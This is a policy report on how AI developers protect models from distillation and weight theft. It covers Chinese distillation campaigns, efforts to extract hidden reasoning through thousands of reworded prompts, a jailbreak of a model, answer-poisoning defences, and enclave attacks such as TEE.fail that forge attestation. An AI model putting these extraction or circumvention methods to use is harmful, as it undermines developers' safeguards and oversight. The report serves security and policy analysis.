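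Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Between them they targeted Claude's ability to write software, use tools and reason through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

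Anthropic gave much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
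| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

Some of this traffic came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' questions to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company.

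### How good the evidence is

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this, and the company has an interest in the result because it competes with these developers and uses their campaigns to argue for tighter export controls on AI chips.

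The American government has backed the accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six firms and call distillation the core of their development strategy. But some of the details cannot be right. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025.

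On 30 September OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators got its models to output reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

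When Anthropic first accused Alibaba of distillation in June, Alibaba did not answer questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also named SenseTime. Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports, it had agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

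Some evidence comes from sources other than the accusers. For *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found Chinese groups distilling Western models. Developers outside China distil models too. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra writes that his lab prefers to distil from models because hiring human experts is slow and expensive. Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much they gain from it.

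### How much ability a student gains

In small experiments, the gains are large on easy tasks and more modest on hard ones. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on output from GPT, Claude and Gemini models that gave only summaries of their reasoning. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached only 12–16%. The near-zero starting score on GSM8K suggests that the small model may not have been giving answers in the form the test required, so part of that gain may be superficial.

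Distillation can also improve a model's work on longer tasks. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model consulted a stronger one whose weights were hidden, then trained on what it had learned. Working alone afterwards, it scored 59.8, against 47.5 for a version that had consulted the stronger model but skipped the distillation. The training also helped on two separate tests of programming and computer work. A student model with 9 billion weights came within 0.3 points of a model of the same generation with nearly four times as many.

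A weaker model can sometimes improve without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a strong and a weak model's attempts at the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions for the weak one. All the know-how in the instructions comes from watching the strong model work. The instructions closed 75–95% of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles.

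But instructions could not give the weak model abilities it lacked, such as deeper calculation. Knowledge may be hard to pass on too. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), researchers gave one teacher model facts that the student did not know and gave another a harder way of combining facts. Students picked up the skill but not the facts. However, the researchers had full access to all the models, and teacher and student started out identical, so the result may not apply to a rival who can see only a hosted model's answers.

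*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a distilled model can match its teacher on one test without keeping the teacher's other abilities, which makes it easy to overrate. In April 2026 the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation appear comparable to the originals only on selected tests and do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer consistently true, and cites the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If he is right, distillation alone cannot explain the result, since a model that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to beat it.

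Distilled text is also a small part of what goes into a large model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 useful tokens, the total would be 151 billion, while developers train leading models on trillions. According to the Zyphra researcher, distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and the large gains come later, when it practises on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A developer that distils still has to pay for that practice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February very mixed, though it says good data in one area can help a developer catch up there much faster.

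Anthropic thinks the effect is larger. It says it got significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. These findings would be very important if others confirmed them, but Anthropic's report gives no figures.

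Epoch AI compared the ways developers with little computing power can keep up, and concluded that distillation seems to bring rivals closer without putting them in front. By its measurements, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and never less than four. The gap might have been longer without distillation, but nobody knows by how much. Hosted access therefore protects a model's weights much better than it protects the model's lead. China took decades to produce the WS-10 after buying its CFM56s, while a developer that sells access to its best model may have only months before a rival catches up.

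### Identity checks and usage limits

A developer can ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic requires this when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. But resellers use false identities, stolen payment cards and access keys stolen from legitimate companies. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects this grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because it is so lucrative.

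Checks also cannot stop a company from buying other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this a harder problem than direct attacks. Checks also require honest customers to hand over documents and wait for approval. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often posed as them.

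Usage limits look promising until one divides the traffic by the number of accounts. Anthropic's figures give these rough averages:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,000 | 273 | 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, forwarded questions, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |

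A programmer whose AI agent works all day can easily send several hundred requests. A limit low enough to stop Zhipu would therefore have cut off some of the developer's best customers, and hardly any limit would have stopped Moonshot. Limits help somewhat by making distillers pay for more accounts, but they cannot do much alone.

### Hiding the reasoning

Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially good training material because it shows a student model how to reach the answer, so developers hide it or show only a summary. The small model in *The Distillation Game* still learned from summaries. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a second model guessed the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from its visible answers. A student trained on both the guesses and the answers scored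 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the answers alone.

Distillers also try to get the teacher model to output its reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that tried over 12,000 differently worded requests, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common trick. That restriction makes the model less flexible for honest software companies, and hiding the reasoning makes it harder for any customer to check how the model reached an answer.

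### Spoiling the answers

A developer can also make its answers less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a contest between teacher and student. In their solution, the developer makes an answer less likely the more a student would learn from it:

New chance of an answer is proportional to: old chance × e^(−λ × value to a student)

λ reflects how much quality the developer is willing to give up. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one with a value of 2 to a student and the other with a value of 0. If λ is 0.5, the useful answer's share falls from 50% to about 27%. But the student can restore the original balance by counting each useful answer about 2.7 times, or e^(0.5 × 2), in training.

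In practice a student can only estimate which answers are useful, but that was enough to weaken the existing defences considerably. Students that weighted the answers scored roughly 1.5 times as high as earlier tests had suggested. The defences also add computing time. On GSM8K, the researchers' own method took about 1.6 times as much as an undefended model, and the best earlier method took 2.9 times as much.

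*DistillGuard* (2026) compares several ways of altering answers and finds them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage and compares it to other AI defences that looked strong until attackers adapted.

The three American agencies nevertheless recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A distiller would find this harder to notice than a ban, but a hospital wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it. If customers learned that a developer did this, they would have reason to doubt every odd answer.

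### Watching for patterns

Detection probably does the most good. A single distillation request looks like any other, but a developer can spot tens of thousands of similar requests from accounts that share payment details. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But *Caliber* (2026) notes that distillers and legitimate heavy users can send similar amounts and kinds of traffic. Distillers also spread their requests over the developer's own API and several cloud platforms, so each company sees only part of the campaign. The agencies want developers and cloud companies to compare what they see.

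Safeguards on one model can push distillers towards another. Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best model on general sale at the time. After Fable's safeguards spoiled its efforts, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought these were less well protected. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not sell to the general public. Restricting sales therefore seems to work better than any of the technical defences, but a developer that does this gives up most of its market.

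The law offers limited help against distillation. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a developer can hardly claim ordinary answers as trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. Toner (2026) warned the Senate that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or take resources from other threats, such as break-ins and disloyal employees. She favoured sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse, which also help against those threats.

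Monitoring also has a drawback, because the developer has to look at what its customers write. Anthropic's September report describes footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, which a user with probable links to the Chinese military had meant to send to Moonshot's model. It also describes the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. A bank or a foreign ministry could reasonably wonder what its own questions might reveal to the developer. Some hosted services promise not to keep customers' text, but Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude had used such a service to hide their questions. Customers who cannot let outsiders see their data may want to run the model on their own machines, which requires a copy of the weights.

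## Placing encrypted weights on a customer's machines

The closest AI counterpart to shipping a closed core to France is sending the customer encrypted weights and having chips in the customer's server decrypt them. The customer can then use the model without sending its data anywhere, but in theory cannot read or copy the weights.

Without encryption, a developer that puts weights on a customer's site has only a contract to protect them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. One of its examples is a model from the French developer Mistral that an employee of an early customer posted online.

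### Why customers want the model on site

NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, says rules on security and where data may be stored had kept some customers in government, health care and finance from using Google's Gemini models. A Gartner analyst quoted by TechTarget said such customers mostly had to settle for open-weight models until 2025.

Governments also want control, because an agency that depends on a hosted model can lose access if the developer or the developer's government cuts it off. SC Media lists three Singapore government bodies among the first to run Gemini on their own premises, and one of them cited its strict rules on where data may be kept. Some countries forbid certain data from leaving but have no Google data centre.

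Some sites have no outside connection. Dave Driggers, head of the AI server rental company Cirrascale, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that financial firms want such "air-gapped" machines because regulators expect the firms to control where everything is. He adds that a private server responds at a steadier speed than a shared one. A local server can also spare factories the delay of sending sensor readings to a distant data centre, and heavy users may want a predictable bill.

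### What developers offer

Google seems to have gone furthest among the leading developers. Its product, Google Distributed Cloud, comes in two versions. According to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), the air-gapped version runs fully disconnected on hardware Google supplies, while the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware with software Google manages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the August 2025 release included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

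For the connected version, the customer buys a server built to Google's specification, with eight NVIDIA chips, directly from Dell. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The server must stay in constant contact with Google, and if contact is lost for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns, according to Google Cloud. In mid-2026 the service supported only Gemini 2.5 Flash and was still a preview, which customers in 15 countries could use for testing but not for business.

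Cirrascale announced a bolder arrangement in April 2026, in which Gemini runs on a disconnected server owned by Cirrascale or the customer. Driggers called it "full blown Gemini", with nothing removed. This arrangement also began as a preview, and he expected general sales to start in June or July.

Other companies have published designs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, names customers' premises as one place to use the technology but does not announce a product. NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents a design that any developer could adopt. TechTarget reported in 2025 that Microsoft's service selling OpenAI's models had no on-premises version.

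What they publish about protecting the weights varies a good deal:

| Product or design | Published protection for the weights |
|---|---|
| Google, connected version | Protected area on the server, constant checks by Google, shutdown after 30 minutes without contact |
| Google and Cirrascale | Weights kept only in memory that empties when the power goes off, shutdown after tampering |
| NVIDIA's design | Encrypted weights, key released only to approved software on genuine chips |
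| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The same basic method, with a long list of ways it could fail |

The Cirrascale claims come from an interview with the seller, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of them.

### From encrypted file to answer

All of these rely on confidential computing, in which a chip sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a process that goes roughly like this:

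1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key service. The encrypted file can then travel over an ordinary network and sit on an ordinary disk.
2. The customer's server starts an approved program in the protected area. As the software loads, the hardware takes a fingerprint of it.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can read. This signed statement is the attestation.
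4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it to the server.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads the model.
6. The customer sends in questions and gets answers back. The developer need not see either.

The fingerprint comes from a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file changes the number completely. The hardware builds up the fingerprint as each piece of software loads:

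New fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint, followed by the hash of the next program)

If a customer secretly added a program to copy the weights, every later fingerprint would be wrong and the key service would not send the key.

Step 5 is more complicated on AI servers because they use two kinds of chip. An ordinary processor prepares the text and loads the weights, and specialised AI chips do most of the arithmetic. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that both need protection, since the processor also handles the unencrypted weights. The H100 was NVIDIA's first AI chip to support confidential computing. Developers can attach an older chip to a protected processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two.

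In principle, a server could calculate directly with encrypted weights and never decrypt them. In *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a paper from the French defence company Thales, Addad, Blanchette and colleagues find this practical only for small, simple models. They consider protected hardware the more mature choice for exported AI, though it ties the buyer to particular chip makers and can leak information indirectly.

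### The program and the key

The program in the protected area handles the developer's weights and the customer's data, so both sides need to trust it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both inspect the source code. Each side can then build the program from that code separately and check that the results are identical. The program must not contain secrets, because it is not encrypted and the customer could reverse-engineer it.

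Old versions of the program are also a danger. After the developer fixes a flaw, the customer may still have the flawed version. The developer has to take that version's fingerprint off the approved list, or the customer could run it, receive the key and use the flaw to get at the weights.

The key service is safest on a machine that the developer controls. The developer can keep that machine offline except when a customer's server needs to start. But if the customer's server is air-gapped, it cannot contact the developer, so someone has to bring the key to the site or keep it there. The chip could make and store the key inside the protected area, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this is hard with some current systems, which have nowhere permanent to store it.

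Cirrascale's customers have to reconnect briefly to Google to get a new version of Gemini. If a customer can never connect, Cirrascale replaces the whole server. Since the model exists only in memory, a power cut would erase it, which a hospital or command post might find hard to accept.

The customer also keeps the encrypted file, and could store it until somebody finds a flaw in the encryption or steals the key. This matters mainly for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since most models soon lose their commercial value.

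Running the model on site also makes it harder for the developer to see how customers use it. Customers could still distill the model, and the developer could no longer detect this by comparing accounts. The developer could put an automatic filter in the protected program, which the customer could not remove without changing the fingerprint. But a filter on one isolated server would miss patterns that only appear across many customers.

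A connection to the developer solves some of these problems, but it also lets the developer turn the model off. Google's 30-minute rule is useful against a customer that disappears with the server, but a foreign government that wanted the model on site for independence would see the rule as a serious defect.

### The locked room and the chip

The chip guards against a curious employee, such as a bank's technician, better than GE's locked room, which relied on rules and a door. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chip's design should stop an administrator from reading the server's memory, attaching ordinary debugging tools or copying unencrypted weights from the disk.

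The locked room was better protected against a determined host than a customer's server is. GE's own staff were inside the room and would have noticed a break-in, but nobody from the developer normally watches the server. A customer can also spend months attacking it in private, try different methods, and buy a second server to practise on.

Unlike Snecma, an AI customer has no share of the revenue to lose if it extracts the weights. The risk of a lawsuit and of losing access to future models is probably enough to deter a bank, but it would do little to deter an intelligence service that took the bank's server, or a government that was itself the customer.

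A failure would also be more serious than in France, because the weights from a single server are a complete working model. The developer therefore has to worry about its least secure customer:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance of a leak at each site)^(number of sites)

The yearly chances below are only illustrations, but they show how quickly the risk grows:

| Sites with the weights | 0.1% chance at each site | 1% chance at each site |
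|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

The formula assumes that leaks at different sites are independent. But most sites would use the same few kinds of chip, so one newly discovered flaw could expose many sites at once.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail, named after "trusted execution environment", the industry's term for a protected area. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker attaches a device to a server's memory and analyses the data that passes through. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 memory, so it affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

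The most serious result concerned attestation. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer's key service might then send that machine the key to decrypt the weights, and its owner could read them without having to break the encryption.

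The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection. They did not need to break into the AI chips themselves, because attestation of those chips depends on the ordinary processor beside them.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, so it does not work over the internet. In a cloud company's data centre, an outsider would have to get past the guards and a dishonest employee would risk being caught. A customer with the server on its own premises already has physical access and may well control the operating system. The attack is therefore a much greater threat to weights on customers' sites than to weights behind hosted access. Its existence is not evidence that anyone has stolen a commercial model this way.

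Intel and AMD both published advisories in response, SecurityWeek reported, but they consider attacks that need physical access outside the scope of these protections. NVIDIA likewise says its on-premises design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that physical access is the threat these protected areas are supposed to stop. The chip makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, where customers mainly worry about hackers and the cloud company's administrators, but it is much harder to defend for servers on customers' premises. NVIDIA's introduction says its design gives the developer "exclusive control of model weights" on such servers, but its own list of exclusions shows that this claim is too strong.

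The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sets the more modest goal of making an attack not worth the trouble, in a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. Schneier on Security describes the TEE.fail attack as cheap, simple and quick. Even if a thief had to buy and ruin several servers, the theft could cost far less than training a similar model.

Google's connected version uses DDR5 memory and Intel's attestation, but that does not prove the attack would work on it, and nobody seems to have published a test. Google also requires customers to register each server's identification numbers, which could help it refuse requests from unknown machines. Registration would help much less if the customer attacked a registered server.

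### RAND's five levels

RAND's study offers a way to say how much protection is enough. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Prompt software updates, access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
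| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few ways to reach the weights, searches for hidden devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

The study includes customers' premises among the places where a developer may have to protect a model. But many of its measures concern the building, such as guards, visitor logs and searches for unauthorised devices. The customer would have to carry these out, even when the customer itself is the threat. A trustworthy hospital could guard a server well against burglars, but if the hospital's owner wanted the weights, the guards would offer little protection because they work for the owner.

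Level 4 in RAND's study requires the protected area to withstand physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA's design does not cover such attacks, so the chips alone cannot bring a customer's site up to level 4. The developer would have to add physical protection that works even against the site's owner.

Another level 4 measure, a hardware limit on how much data can leave, suits language models well because their answers are small. If a server writes 5,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends out 20,000 bytes a second. Smuggling out a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about 19 months. The limit would not help if the attacker read the memory directly. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

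The experts also disagreed about the highest security levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Almost all the experts who raised confidential computing considered it an important next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production. Google has since brought it to customers' premises, though the attacks of 2025 suggest that RAND's doubts were justified.

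Developers' public security claims are mostly about their own systems. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its new security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, so the standard is at about RAND's level 3 or slightly below. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for dangerous models, not to claim that it has met them. Google's documentation for Gemini on customers' hardware describes the protective technology without assigning it a level.

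### Developer staff on site

The most direct way to copy GE would be for the developer to station its own staff beside the server. Google sends a technician to install the software, but this is more like delivering an engine than guarding its core. The visit is still useful because the customer buys the server from Dell and could alter it before the technician arrives.

Permanent guards are expensive. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,700 of them, so keeping one person beside the server at all times takes at least five employees. That expense might be acceptable for a government with a large data centre but not for a bank with a single server. GE's fitters only had to be present while they assembled an engine, whereas the weights are at risk for as long as they remain on the site.

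Like GE's fitters, the guards could raise the alarm but could not stop the police from entering. Many customers would also refuse the guards, because an agency that doesn't trust a foreign company with its data is unlikely to want that company's employees in its server room.

A third party could host the server instead. Cirrascale offers to do this in its own data centres, where neither Google nor the customer has routine physical access. This seems a good compromise for a bank that mainly wants a private machine, but it is less useful to a government that insists on keeping everything on its own premises.

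### Seals and cabinets

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet. A seal would have been useful on an engine core, because GE could have stopped sending cores while the French were still trying to understand the first one. For weights, the warning would probably come too late, because a thief could copy the file before the next inspection. The seal would still deter customers who feared losing the service.

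A cabinet that erases the weights when someone opens it would be better. Driggers says Cirrascale's server does something similar. If anyone violates the protection, the machine switches off, loses the model and records the violation, and must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. The interview does not explain what the server can detect, so it is unclear whether this works against a careful physical attack.

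RAND recommends developing AI hardware modeled on the hardware security modules that banks use to guard their cryptographic keys. But a security module is a small device that rarely needs repair. Google's certified server has eight AI chips and six 2,800-watt power supplies, and needs a lot of cooling. The customer has to maintain it under the connected arrangement, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A server that erased the model whenever someone replaced a failed part would be inconvenient to maintain, but one that allowed repairs would give an attacker an excuse to open it.

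### Weaker models for less trusted sites

A developer could also limit the damage by sending a less valuable model. Google's connected service still offered Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2026, about a year after its release, although Sambi had announced in April that newer Flash models were available in preview. Google does not give security as the reason, and a smaller model is also easier to run on one server.

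Addad and colleagues propose something similar for military AI. The country that develops a system would let the supplier train a separate export version on only part of its data, and could adjust the system's performance before export. The buyer could then retrain that version on its own data. This would protect the original model even if the buyer broke every rule, because the original would never be exported.

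For general-purpose models, the difficulty is that free ones are only about 4 to 10 months behind. A customer's advantage from waiting for a closed model is roughly:

Remaining lead = how far open-weight models are behind − how long the developer waits

If a developer waited six months before sending its best model to a less trusted site, the customer would receive a model somewhere between two months behind the best free model and four months ahead of it. A longer delay would make theft almost harmless but give the customer little reason to buy. The customer might still buy for the technical support or to avoid using a Chinese model.

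The developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern it can later use to prove where a copy came from. Addad and colleagues say such marks can survive retraining. If each customer's copy carried a different mark, the developer could tell which site leaked. The risk of being identified should make a company more careful, but a government that used a stolen model only on its own secret systems would never have to show it to anyone.

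Placing encrypted weights is therefore a reasonable risk when the customer is a bank or hospital in a friendly country, with a modest model and much to lose from a lawsuit. It is a poor risk when a government wants the best model on a disconnected server, because the government has the means to attack the chip and little to fear from being caught. The developer may also need its own government's permission to put weights abroad, which could rule out some sites.

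## Government licences for weights and for access to models

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have treated the most advanced weights much as the law treated GE's core in 1972. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required developers to get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending such weights abroad. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. A year later it went further than the rule in one respect, by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

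### The 2025 rule on weights

The rule covered closed-weight models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Leading chips of the time could each do roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training, so a developer with 10,000 of them would have needed about nine and a half months to reach that threshold.

The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a computing budget before they start training. But as methods improve, models need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold covers less. If that requirement keeps falling quickly, a developer could soon match a controlled model without needing a licence. The bureau said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

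Officials would have started from a presumption of refusal. The bureau reasoned that a terrorist group with the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that having the weights makes a model's safeguards easier to remove.

Companies based in 18 friendly countries or territories, including France, could have received weights without a licence if they stored them securely. They could also have stored the weights in most other countries, though not in China or other countries of concern. An Indian bank would therefore have had little chance of getting the weights, but an American or French cloud company could have held them in a data centre in India and sold the bank access. GE did something similar in France, where its own staff kept custody of the core.

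AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the storage conditions. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, in server rooms without windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. An independent assessor had to check the site every year, and the operator had to check whether anyone with unescorted access had worked for the governments, armed forces or intelligence services of countries of concern.

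Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to carry the weights out in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-secured API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63,000 bytes, or some 16,000 tokens of text, per second. A single server might stay below that, but a busy data centre would not.

The rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This resembled GE's delay in exporting the core, because the control on a closed model would have ended once open-weight models caught up with it, probably within a year.

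The rule also exempted open-weight models, which is harder to defend. A developer would have needed a licence to sell its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The bureau's reasons were sensible at the time: open models were weaker, none was known to have passed the threshold, and researchers and small companies benefited from them. But a developer that found the licence too burdensome could have avoided it by publishing its weights, whereas GE could hardly have avoided the munitions rules by publishing the F101's drawings.

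On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Much of that complaint concerned chips, which the rule also rationed by country. The rule had imposed no new restrictions on hosted access to models.

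### Eighteen days in June

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for the strongest models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence.

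Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, whether in Paris, California or on its own staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

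Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic thought the government was really responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

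The two explanations could both be true, since officials may have feared that a foreign intelligence service would use the jailbreak. But the government published no evidence for outsiders to judge how serious the danger was, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Its letter credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on standards and releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter gave no details. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and by the next day Fable was back on general sale.

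OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Officials approved a wider launch about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also says that the order created compulsory approval in practice.

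They are probably right about the pressure, because a developer that has just watched its rival lose two products in an evening will find it hard to refuse a request. The administration reportedly finished the framework behind this pressure in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

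### Is using a model an export?

The June order also raised the legal question of whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as an export. GE's licence never raised that question, because nobody doubted that shipping an engine core to France was an export. A person in Paris who uses Fable receives only text. The closest comparison is an airline passenger, who benefits from a CFM56 without receiving any of GE's turbine technology.

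American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer there, the law can count that as an export to France. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model does not qualify, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough to count as an export, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

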